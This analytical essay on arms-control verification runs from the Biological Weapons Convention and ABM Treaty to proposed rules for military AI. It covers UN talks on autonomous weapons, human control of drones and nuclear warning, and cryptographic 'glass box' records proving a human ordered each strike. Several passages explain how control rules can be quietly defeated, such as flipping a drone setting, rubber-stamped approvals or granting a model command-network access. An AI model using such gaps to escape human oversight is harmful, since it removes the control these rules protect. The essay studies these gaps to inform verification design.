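The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has a similar test. Members may not keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. But the convention has no standing body of inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

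The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists argued about the cause until Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

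Inspectors would have had a harder job than they do with chemicals, because germs multiply. Given enough food and tank space, a gram of bacteria that doubled every hour would grow to about a tonne in 20 hours. A laboratory with a legal sample of anthrax and access to a vaccine plant could therefore be days away from a forbidden quantity. Even so, inspectors might well have caught the Soviet programme, because its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had 20,000-litre fermenters, far larger than defensive research could need.

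The Biological Weapons Convention allows protective work, which makes purpose even harder to judge. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how well it would spread them. The American government considered this defensive and therefore legal. It probably would not have accepted that argument from a Russian laboratory doing the same work.

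Members spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, they thought the inspections were too weak to meet the transparency requirement and too revealing to meet the security requirement.

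### Testing "in an ABM mode"

The Soviet Union had thousands of ordinary anti-aircraft missiles, so the ABM Treaty's limit of 100 launchers would have meant little if those missiles could shoot down nuclear warheads. Each side therefore agreed not to give its other missiles, launchers and radars the capability to counter long-range missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The testing ban was easier to check than the capability ban. The reasoning behind it, as with the counting rule in SALT II, was that no military would depend on a defence it had never tested.

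The treaty did not define the phrase. The American delegation gave its own reading in April 1972, recorded in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). An interceptor missile would break the rule if it flew against a target that moved like a long-range missile, took part in a test of ABM equipment at the same test range, or flew higher than the targets air defences are meant to shoot down. A radar would break it by tracking such a long-range missile target as it re-entered the atmosphere. The other side had a fair chance of observing all of these events from a distance. The treaty also banned the development of mobile and space-based defences, but the two sides understood this ban to begin only when equipment left the laboratory for field tests, because neither could see inside the other's laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic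 Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

Observing a test did not always settle whether it was legal. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* accused the Soviet Union of repeatedly testing anti-aircraft missiles in an ABM mode, at altitudes above 100,000 feet, which is higher than almost any aircraft flies. But in 1972 the Pentagon's head of research, John Foster, had told the Senate that tests up to 40 kilometres, or about 131,000 feet, should count as ordinary air defence if the target was slow enough. Americans could therefore disagree about whether a test between those two heights was a breach.

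Radars caused more trouble, because one that watches for aircraft or satellites may also see warheads. In 1978 the two countries agreed that a radar was not breaking the rule just because a missile passed through its field of view, as the American commissioner explained in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978). Doubtful cases would go to the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance. The Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) went further, barring both sides from launching ABM interceptors from a test range, or long-range missiles towards it, while air-defence equipment there was running. A country forced to break this rule by the appearance of an unidentified aircraft had to tell the other within 30 days. The two sides could then judge compliance by whether a radar was on during a launch, without having to work out why an operator had switched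 it on.

The treaty also contained an exemption based on purpose. The treaty restricted radars with electronically steered beams if their average power in watts multiplied by their antenna area in square metres exceeded three million, but it allowed them for tracking objects in space. The Soviet Union said this was the purpose of a radar it built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, while the United States said the radar was there to warn of missile attack. The Federation of American Scientists thought the dispute depended on "interpretation of intent".

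The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. Anyone with satellite photographs could see that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was hundreds of kilometres inland and faced across Siberia. In 1988 the United States said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviet government admitted the violation the next year and agreed to dismantle the radar. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the ABM Treaty survived the dispute and that the two countries concluded the INF Treaty during it.

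New technology weakened the test rule more than cheating did. In 1972 the shortest-range missile that counted as strategic, a Soviet submarine missile, could fly 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, and the United States wanted defences against weapons of that kind. It proposed that a defence should fall under the treaty only if a test had shown that it could hit targets moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. Modern long-range missiles reach at least 7 kilometres a second. Russia no longer trusted the assumption behind the test rule, and objected that American interceptors might be able to stop its missiles even if nobody had ever tested them against targets that fast.

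The 1997 compromise kept the limit on test targets and exempted interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second from the ABM Treaty if their tests stayed within that limit. Each country would judge for itself whether its faster interceptors complied with the treaty. The agreement never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

### Promises not to strike first

A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first does not require a state to give up any of them. China has maintained this pledge since its first nuclear test in 1964. India has a similar policy but reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. In 2019, India's defence minister said that future policy would depend on circumstances.

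The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, dates the end of the promise to a draft Russian military doctrine of May 1992, which the government confirmed in November 1993. The Soviet Union made the pledge when its conventional forces in Europe were larger than NATO's, and Russia dropped it once its army had collapsed and it expected to need nuclear weapons to compensate. This suggests that other countries could learn something about Soviet interests in 1982 from the pledge, but that it did little to bind later leaders.

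A breach of a no-first-use pledge would be obvious only after the weapon had gone off. Before then, outsiders can only check whether a country's forces fit its pledge. China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles fits a no-first-use policy because it makes a sudden attack harder. If China is now putting warheads on some missiles, as the US Department of Defense suspects, its forces fit the pledge less well than before, though the pledge hasn't changed.

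### Missiles aimed at nothing

In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would detarget their long-range nuclear missiles by 30 May that year. This meant changing a setting inside the missiles, which did not have to be moved or altered in any other way. Russia signed a similar statement with Britain a month after the declaration.

FAS reports that three of the four types of American missile held no targeting information. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference point for its computer, so crews set it to an area of open ocean. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in 1997 that the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. He said a single order over a computer network could aim all the silo-based missiles at the United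 States again in ten seconds. Russian procedures for launching under attack took about 15 minutes, so detargeting would have added about 1 per cent to the time needed for a deliberate strike.

Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, said the agreement had greatly reduced the danger of an accidental launch. Blair disagreed. He said a Russian missile launched by mistake would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago, while an American one would fall in the ocean. If he was right, detargeting protected Russians from an accidental launch but not Americans.

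Nobody could verify that Russia had stopped aiming its missiles at the United States. *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* (1997) quotes a letter in which William Perry, then defence secretary, admitted that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". By the count of Weldon, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee, Clinton had by then told audiences at least 130 times that Russian missiles no longer pointed at the country. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) covers an amendment with which Weldon tried to make the president certify whether the claim was verifiable and how quickly Russia could reverse the change. Ronald Dellums, who opposed the amendment, shared Weldon's concern but doubted that anyone could certify these points.

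Inspections would not have helped much. To confirm the setting, inspectors would have had to look inside the guidance computer, where they might have learned the missile's wartime targets, and their finding would have been reliable for only ten seconds after they left. Removing warheads from missiles would have been a far stronger step, because putting them back takes hours or days and other countries might notice the work.

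*Nukes Without Targets*, in The Moscow Times, reported that some observers dismissed the deal as purely symbolic, but it argued that the deal had far-reaching implications for nuclear planning. Blair's account gives little support to that claim. In August 2023, after calls in Russia to aim the missiles at the United States and Britain again, the Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the 1994 statements were political and had never been legally binding. It did not announce that Russia had ended them, and the missiles would look the same either way.

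### Telling military from civilian uses

These agreements suggest that success depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) set out to test this across every major type of weapon. They describe each technology along two dimensions, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, whereas Jervis had asked whether they can tell attack from defence. Distinguishability depends on what the equipment looks like, how countries develop it, where they put it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

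As in Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections must be closer when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they are riskier when the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail when both problems occur together, a combination they call the "dead zone".

They examined 24 technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases in all.

| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
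|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Agreements in 2 of 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970, early spacecraft | Agreements in 16 of 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery; in 3 of them, victors imposed the terms on a defeated country |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements in 3 of 6 cases: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology | Agreement in 1 of 5 cases: modern biotechnology, but not cyber weapons, recent drones, spacecraft since 1970 or motor vehicles |

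In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. During talks on a missile freeze in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By 1971 the military missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so analysts could easily tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites for the 1972 freeze, but the satellites would have been less useful if the rockets had still looked alike.

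A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted they would never use the shuttle as a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

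Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. Countries still accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe think this is because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but not that they would learn about the army.

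Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 cases strongly support their theory, which is probably too generous. They coded the cases themselves, and some of the failures have simpler explanations. The lack of a treaty on motor vehicles, for example, may only mean that nobody wanted one. The placement of chemical and biological weapons is a bigger problem. Modern chemical and biological technology get the same scores. Both are rated as niche in the armed forces and widespread in the economy, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Yet chemical technology is in the group where the theory expects intrusive inspections, and biological technology is in the dead zone. Because the scores are the same, the theory's two dimensions cannot explain why the chemical weapons convention has inspectors and the biological weapons convention does not. The fact that germs multiply,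 while chemicals stay the same weight, may explain more.

They expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone, because military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones and both will be widespread. But their categories describe whole technologies, and a treaty can restrict one visible use of a technology. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep making them.

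### Bans that held without inspectors

Some bans on use have lasted without any verification. In 1899 a declaration at The Hague banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies have largely kept to both bans, and campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons often cite the laser ban as a precedent.

Perhaps these weapons had little military value. Soldiers can usually shoot an enemy they could blind, and smoke or goggles can stop a laser. Hard-jacketed bullets go through cover and body armour better than expanding ones. But governments sometimes saw a use for them. Britain defended its expanding "dum-dum" bullets at The Hague, saying that ordinary ones did not stop charging fighters in colonial wars, and accepted the ban only in 1907. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for sale,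 and the American army was developing a laser that fitted on a rifle. The Pentagon cancelled that laser shortly before diplomats agreed on the protocol.

Breaches of both bans also leave evidence. Surgeons can recognise the wounds, and an enemy can capture the ammunition or the laser. This makes retaliation possible, and fear of it gives each side a reason to hold back. For example, if the first side to use a banned weapon gains 10 units in the first month, before the enemy copies it, and each side then loses 2 units a month, breaking the ban brings that side a net gain of 6 in a three-month war but a net loss of 12 in a year-long one. If the enemy can never copy the weapon, breaking the ban brings a net gain however long the war lasts.

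Low value, visible breaches and fear of retaliation all predict that armies would leave lasers and bullets alone, so those cases do not show which explanation matters most. Poison gas is a better test, since several governments plainly thought it was useful. Britain and Germany both had large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them against each other's forces. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, all against enemies who could do little to reply in kind. These attacks were visible, so visibility was not enough to prevent them. The threat of retaliation does not always preserve a ban either. The interwar rules that protected merchant crews from submarines collapsed in the Second World War, because sinking ships without warning was too valuable to give up and each side's breaches gave the other an excuse.

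All of this evidence concerns weapons that would have to be used on a battlefield, in view of the enemy. It is much weaker evidence about whether countries would obey a ban on something they can do in private. In the 1980s, apart from the arguments about Sverdlovsk, the Biological Weapons Convention might also have seemed to be working, even though the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people.

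## What AI agreements on permitted behaviour limit

The bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets could work without inspectors partly because a breach would leave wounds that surgeons could recognise. Most rules that governments have written or proposed for AI also limit conduct, but a breach may leave no evidence. Of the five texts in the table, only an American bill would ban AI systems for their capabilities.

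| Text | Status | What it restricts | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US-Chinese statement, November 2024** | Political statement by two leaders | Letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons | Conduct |
| **Directive 3000.09, revised January 2023** | Internal policy of the US Defense Department | How the department designs, approves and uses autonomous weapons | Conduct |
| **UN experts' report, September 2026** | Elements for a possible agreement, not binding | How armed forces use weapons that can choose and attack targets alone | Conduct, for weapons defined by capability |
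| **Paris Call, November 2026** | Voluntary pledge by countries and companies | How developers test AI and report incidents | Conduct |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026** | Bill in the US Congress | Superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits | Capability |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House summary of their meeting. Neither country had to give up a weapon or a computer, and both could still use AI for everything that leads up to the decision, such as interpreting radar data or ranking a president's options. The Biden administration had made a wider commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which was to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for carrying it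 out.

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a human to approve every strike, though people often think it does one or the other. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so any assessment it reserves for the operator must be made by a human. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in an emergency, and the department can rewrite the directive without asking another country.

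The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security places limits on developers but few on what their systems may do. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

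Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the opposite approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, whatever their owners meant to do with them. Its sponsors reasoned much as the SALT negotiators did, who worked backwards from the attack they feared to something they could limit earlier. But a silo is visible in a photograph, while finding a forbidden trait in an AI system requires testing. The list of traits also has to leave out ordinary products, and the magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

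### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which states added the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few of them can block a text that the rest support. On 4 September 2026, their group of government experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, gives the definition of an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology "that is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

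Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told delegates that the word "capable" governed the rest of the definition, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. It made no difference what a system was designed for or what its main function was. The group had considered definitions based on those criteria and had not adopted them. Under this reading, a drone that can choose and attack targets by itself is an autonomous weapon even if its owner always makes it wait for an operator.

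The definition only determines which weapons the rules cover, and the rules are mostly about use. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have banned using an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. It also listed measures for keeping humans in control: commanders should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks; a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement; and somebody should be able to switch it off in time.

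That draft also limited possession. States were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the few they needed for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch removed the paragraph the day before the group adopted its report. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken duties states already had. The United Nations transcript shows that Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The paragraph would probably have restricted little, because a state could nearly always name a lawful use for a weapon. For example, a weapon that is unlawful in a city may be lawful against warships on the open sea.

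The convention's members met again in November to decide what to do with the report. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

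### One machine, two settings

A drone that waits for an operator and a drone that attacks by itself can have the same body, camera, chips and AI model, and may differ only in one line of a settings file. The American air force could mark its cruise-missile bombers with curved fairings so that observers could distinguish them from other B-52s in satellite images. A similar mark on a drone would reveal very little if its owner could change the setting without altering the airframe.

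The result of an attack also doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target, because a burnt-out tank looks the same in both cases. Watching tests reveals less than it did under the ABM Treaty, when each side could observe the other's missiles and radars at work. An army can test target selection in an office on recorded video. When it does fly a drone, observers see it find and strike a target, as it would with an operator in charge.

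A soldier ordered to hold fire has always looked the same as one ordered to shoot. But orders to soldiers pass through many people, who remember them and may object or talk. A technician can send a new setting to a thousand drones at once, and few people need to know. Detargeting nuclear missiles had the same weakness.

### Two identical drones

Two drones of the same type may both be able to recognise tanks, while only one requires an operator's approval before it attacks. A rule requiring that approval limits conduct, since the owner may keep both drones and both have the same capabilities. Both are autonomous weapons under the September definition.

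Even the instruction to a single drone can make a legal difference. In den Bosch told delegates that personnel might pick out a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. He distinguished this from giving the system a category of targets and letting it choose among them, which leaves the system within the definition. An officer who orders a drone to attack any tank in a valley, rather than one particular column, has therefore left the choice of target to the drone.

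The drone's operator and technicians know which setting it has. An enemy might learn something by jamming the radio link, because if the drone still attacks, nobody is approving the attack at that moment. But the operator may have picked the target before the link failed, and many versions of a human-control rule would allow that.

The number of operators is better evidence. Suppose an army plans to attack with 1,000 drones in ten minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each target. One operator can approve 20 attacks in that time, so the army needs 50 operators. If it has trained only 20, they can approve 400 attacks, and the other 600 drones must hold fire or attack without approval. A rival who learned these numbers would have good reason to doubt the army's promise. Having 50 operators would not prove that the promise was sincere, because the army could train them and then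 not use them.

If the software is already on board, the owner can switch to the forbidden setting in seconds. A limit on capability would make the switch slower. States could agree, for example, to build drones without the computing power to recognise targets. But drones also use onboard computers to navigate, especially when the enemy jams their signals, and armies will not readily give up that ability. Before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye stated for the record that it did not rule out autonomous functions for navigation and self-protection within a mission that a human had authorised.

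### Thirty seconds to approve

Suppose a human must confirm each report from a missile warning system before it goes to the country's leaders. The duty officer has thirty seconds to do this and has never rejected a report.

A rule that requires an officer to approve a machine's recommendations formally puts a human in control, but if the officer approves all of them, the results would be the same without the officer. For the officer to exercise judgement, the rule would also have to provide some basis for disagreeing with the machine, which means time and a second source of information.

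In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way, but the officer Stanislav Petrov disagreed and told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Someone with thirty seconds and only the machine's display to go on would have had little chance to reason like that.

An officer who approves every report may be careless, or every report may have been correct. The officer's own commanders could find out which by secretly adding false alarms to drills. If a careful officer catches 80 per cent of them, the chance of missing three in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 per cent, so an officer who approves all three is probably not checking. A foreign government cannot run this test, and could at most hope to see a human sitting at a desk, as the rule requires.

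A government could remove this officer from the system in minutes without changing what the system does. Giving the officer real control could take years, because the government might need more sensors, or missiles that can survive an attack so that its leaders do not have to respond immediately.

In the last week of the UN talks, Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate said that an air-defence system may face threats that arrive within seconds, and that a human was unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the exchange. If people cannot intervene during the attack, they have to use their judgement earlier, when they decide where to switch the system on and what it may shoot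 at. Bangladesh warned at the same meeting that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural".

Both have a point, but about different weapons. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over empty sea can do only limited harm by mistake, and its crew can judge the danger in advance. Nobody can judge in advance whether a particular warning of nuclear attack will be true.

### One model in two offices

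In the last case, a military headquarters uses copies of one AI model in its planning office and its operations room. The copy in the planning office drafts commands, which staff officers read, correct and send, while the copy in the operations room sends commands to the drones itself. The copies are identical, but only the one in the operations room has permission to use the command network.

A rule against letting AI issue commands therefore limits what the headquarters connects the model to. The network's administrators would know which copy can issue commands, and records of past commands might show who or what sent them. Even a thorough study of the model itself would find no difference between the copies in the two offices. An administrator could give the planning office's copy the same access in a few minutes.

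The staff could also defeat the rule without changing any permission. If busy officers in the planning office start forwarding every draft unread, they are checking the drafts no more than the officer with thirty seconds does. This could happen gradually, without anyone deciding to break the rule.

The UN definition might well cover both offices. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. Sari explains that this left out, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted wording is looser and covers components "operating together". Sari argues that, read literally, it could cover parts of a network of sensors and computers simply because they are capable of helping to find or choose a target. Different parts may do each job in different circumstances, so people cannot always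 tell in advance which combination is the weapon.

A ban on possessing the model would prevent its use for drafting as well as the forbidden use. A headquarters that wanted to make its promise harder to break could put the planning office on a separate network with no connection to the weapons. To break the rule, someone would then have to install a connection, and an inspector in the building might notice the work.

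### Why a worst-case planner would discount the promise

In all three cases the owner has the capability to do what the agreement forbids and promises not to use it that way, so the agreement is a statement about intentions. A rival can seldom see whether the owner is keeping the promise, and the owner can break it within minutes. A worst-case planner must assume that the other side's drones will attack without waiting for human approval, and will want drones that can do the same. If planners on both sides reason like this, their governments can sign the agreement and keep automating.

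A government that weighs the odds might behave differently from one that plans for the worst case. Suppose its defences wait for human approval, and it would lose 100 units if they faced a fully automated attack. Automating them would prevent that loss but cause a loss of 60, mostly through accidents. With no agreement, it puts the chance of facing such an attack at 80 per cent, so keeping humans in control has an expected loss of 80, and it automates. If an agreement lowers its estimate to 50 per cent, the expected loss falls to 50, and it keeps humans in control. The worst-case planner compares 100 with 60 in both cases and automates.

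The agreement can therefore be useful even to a government that still fears cheating, but only if signing has changed its estimate of how likely cheating is. A promise that a state loses nothing by making or breaking would not change that estimate, but defenders of limits on conduct have two reasons for thinking that a promise of human control can.

Armed forces cannot change their habits as fast as their software. An army that wants a person to approve each strike has to train operators, buy consoles and radio links, write procedures and practise them in exercises. Foreign observers can see some of this, and defectors or procurement records may reveal more. An army that has always fought with operators would also take a risk by dropping them on the first day of a war, because it would have little experience of how its drones behaved without them.

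This evidence can show that an army is breaking its promise, but it is weaker proof that the army is keeping it. An army with far too few operators cannot be keeping its word, but one with plenty may still have practised the forbidden setting in a simulator. An army can also stop using operators more easily than it can train them, so the time training takes protects a rival less than a long construction programme would.

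The other reason is that a state may want human control for its own safety. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew, after the system mistook the aircraft for a missile. Commanders who remember such accidents have reason to keep people involved even without a treaty. So do leaders who do not want a machine to start a nuclear war. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that the designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union kept officers in a bunker to make the final decision.

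Perimeter supports the argument from self-interest and weakens the one from visible procedures. Soviet leaders kept humans in the system without any agreement, but the public outside Russia learned of this only after the Cold War, so it could hardly have reassured anyone. Self-interest also varies with the weapon. A nuclear power whose submarines can survive an attack loses little by waiting for a human decision, but an army that waits for one after its drones lose their radio link can't complete the attack. Biden and Xi's promise is believable mainly because neither had much to gain by breaking it, which is also why it probably changed little.

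### Is "meaningful human control" a rule?

The British campaign group Article 36 began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the ICRC still uses it. Critics ask how anyone would know whether control was meaningful. An officer with thirty seconds to decide has control in one sense but not in another. The American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more exact. The December 2025 UN draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

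In the final week of talks, delegates argued over the order of those words after the chair proposed "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase might suggest that somebody had to supervise a weapon all the time. Britain also supported it, arguing that some controls lie in equipment and administration, while the judgement must be human. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both words. Türkiye said that, as it understood the text, the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia went further at a meeting later that month, calling human control important but saying each state should decide what form it took, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These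 governments could accept the same wording partly because it left their disagreement unresolved.

Defenders of the phrase can reply that the laws of war already depend on similar standards. An attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no treaty gives a number for "excessive". The ICRC told the meeting that existing law does not always require direct control over a weapon, but that people must control its effects in a specific attack, which the listed measures help them do. It considered all the measures required, although the details vary. Canada denied that they were cumulative obligations. Earlier in the year, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) had criticised the draft for calling for human control without making clear that a lack of it should lead to a prohibition.

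A loose standard can work when investigators judge a single attack afterwards, using witnesses and records. It is much less useful to a rival who wants to know now whether a whole army is complying. For that purpose, the measures could set numerical limits, such as two hours, ten square kilometres and five attacks for each launch. The ICRC accepted that the measures set no thresholds for area or time. The version under discussion had also dropped the number of attacks from the list, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

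Rules about targets would be easier to check than rules about who made the decision, because a wreck at least shows what the weapon hit. In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two such rules that were missing from the draft: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second rule would exclude buses. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by noon, and a weapon that cannot tell the difference should not attack it. Even then, a state whose drone had destroyed a bus could reply that an operator had approved the strike, and that the rule on autonomous weapons therefore did not apply.

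## Ways to check how an AI system acted

A state may claim that an operator approved a drone strike. Outsiders could test that claim by examining the drone's software to see whether it can attack without an operator's approval, or by looking for evidence of who ordered that strike.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) concluded that inspecting software would not work and proposed a way to prove afterwards that a person had ordered an attack. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons.

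### Why inspectors can't rely on the software

A ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to check, because bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings are visible. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and in *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) expects those countries to keep them. A realistic treaty would therefore allow drones that a person controls remotely but forbid those drones from attacking autonomously. Inspectors would have to show that a permitted drone has no hidden autonomous option, a task Gubrud and Altmann call "virtually impossible".

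Inspecting a system's code would be difficult because inspectors would be looking for something that may not be there, so they would have to understand the whole program. Gubrud (2014) points out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that even clear and well-documented code can be hard to read. An army could also disguise or encrypt the part that matters. Armies would refuse such an inspection as too intrusive, since an enemy who learned how a drone recognises targets would also learn how to fool it.

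Altmann notes that even if an army let inspectors read its code and they found no violation, it could upload a different version soon after they left. Better tools for reading code would not solve this problem, because the inspectors' finding could be out of date within minutes.

Gubrud and Altmann still expected some warning before an attack. They thought an army would need to test powerful autonomous weapons extensively and could hardly hide tests on that scale. Their argument is weaker if much of the testing can be done indoors on recorded video.

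Gubrud proposed that a state prove that a person ordered each attack, rather than that it has no autonomous weapons. The state already has the evidence to do so, and it can show what happened in one attack without revealing everything its software can do.

### One attack through the glass box

In a hypothetical case, an operator at a control station is watching video from a drone. At 14:02:31 the operator selects a truck on the screen, and at 14:02:40 gives the order to fire. The station records everything the operator sees and every command, while another camera films the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander each carry a physical key with an identifying code, and the weapon will not work without the keys.

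The army keeps a record of the attack, which covers the few seconds around the selection and the order. A device at the console then computes a hash of the record, a short code that works as a digital seal. A common type of hash is 64 characters long whether the video lasts ten seconds or an hour. If anyone later changes a single bit of the record, its hash will no longer match, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash. The device stores the hash with the time of the order, 14:02:40. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open to everyone, unlike those of a black box.

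A second glass box on the drone detects the missile launch and stores the time, 14:02:41, and a hash of the drone's own data. It also stores the hash and time stamp that the console sends to the drone, which shows that the drone and the console were in contact. The order must also come before the shot. If the drone's box had recorded the launch at 14:02:38, the order could not have caused it.

Inspectors from the treaty organisation visit from time to time, check that the boxes work and copy the codes into an archive. Altmann later added that armies could send the codes over a secure connection. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station beforehand, and the station would store both hashes.

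Eight months later, another country alleges that the drone chose the truck by itself. The inspectors ask for the record, compute its hash and compare the result with the code in their archive. If the two match, the army has not altered the video since the day of the attack, and the inspectors can watch the operator select the truck. If they differ or there is no record to show, the army has to explain why.

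Altmann accepts the delay because armies would not tolerate live monitoring, which could interfere with operations and help an enemy get useful information. He expects it to last months, though probably not much more than a year.

Gubrud suggests that inspectors could also open some records at random, without waiting for a complaint. Suppose an army carries out 5,000 drone attacks in a year, and 1 per cent of them have no valid record of a human order. If inspectors ask for 100 records, their chance of finding at least one attack without a valid record is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With 300 records, it is about 95 per cent.

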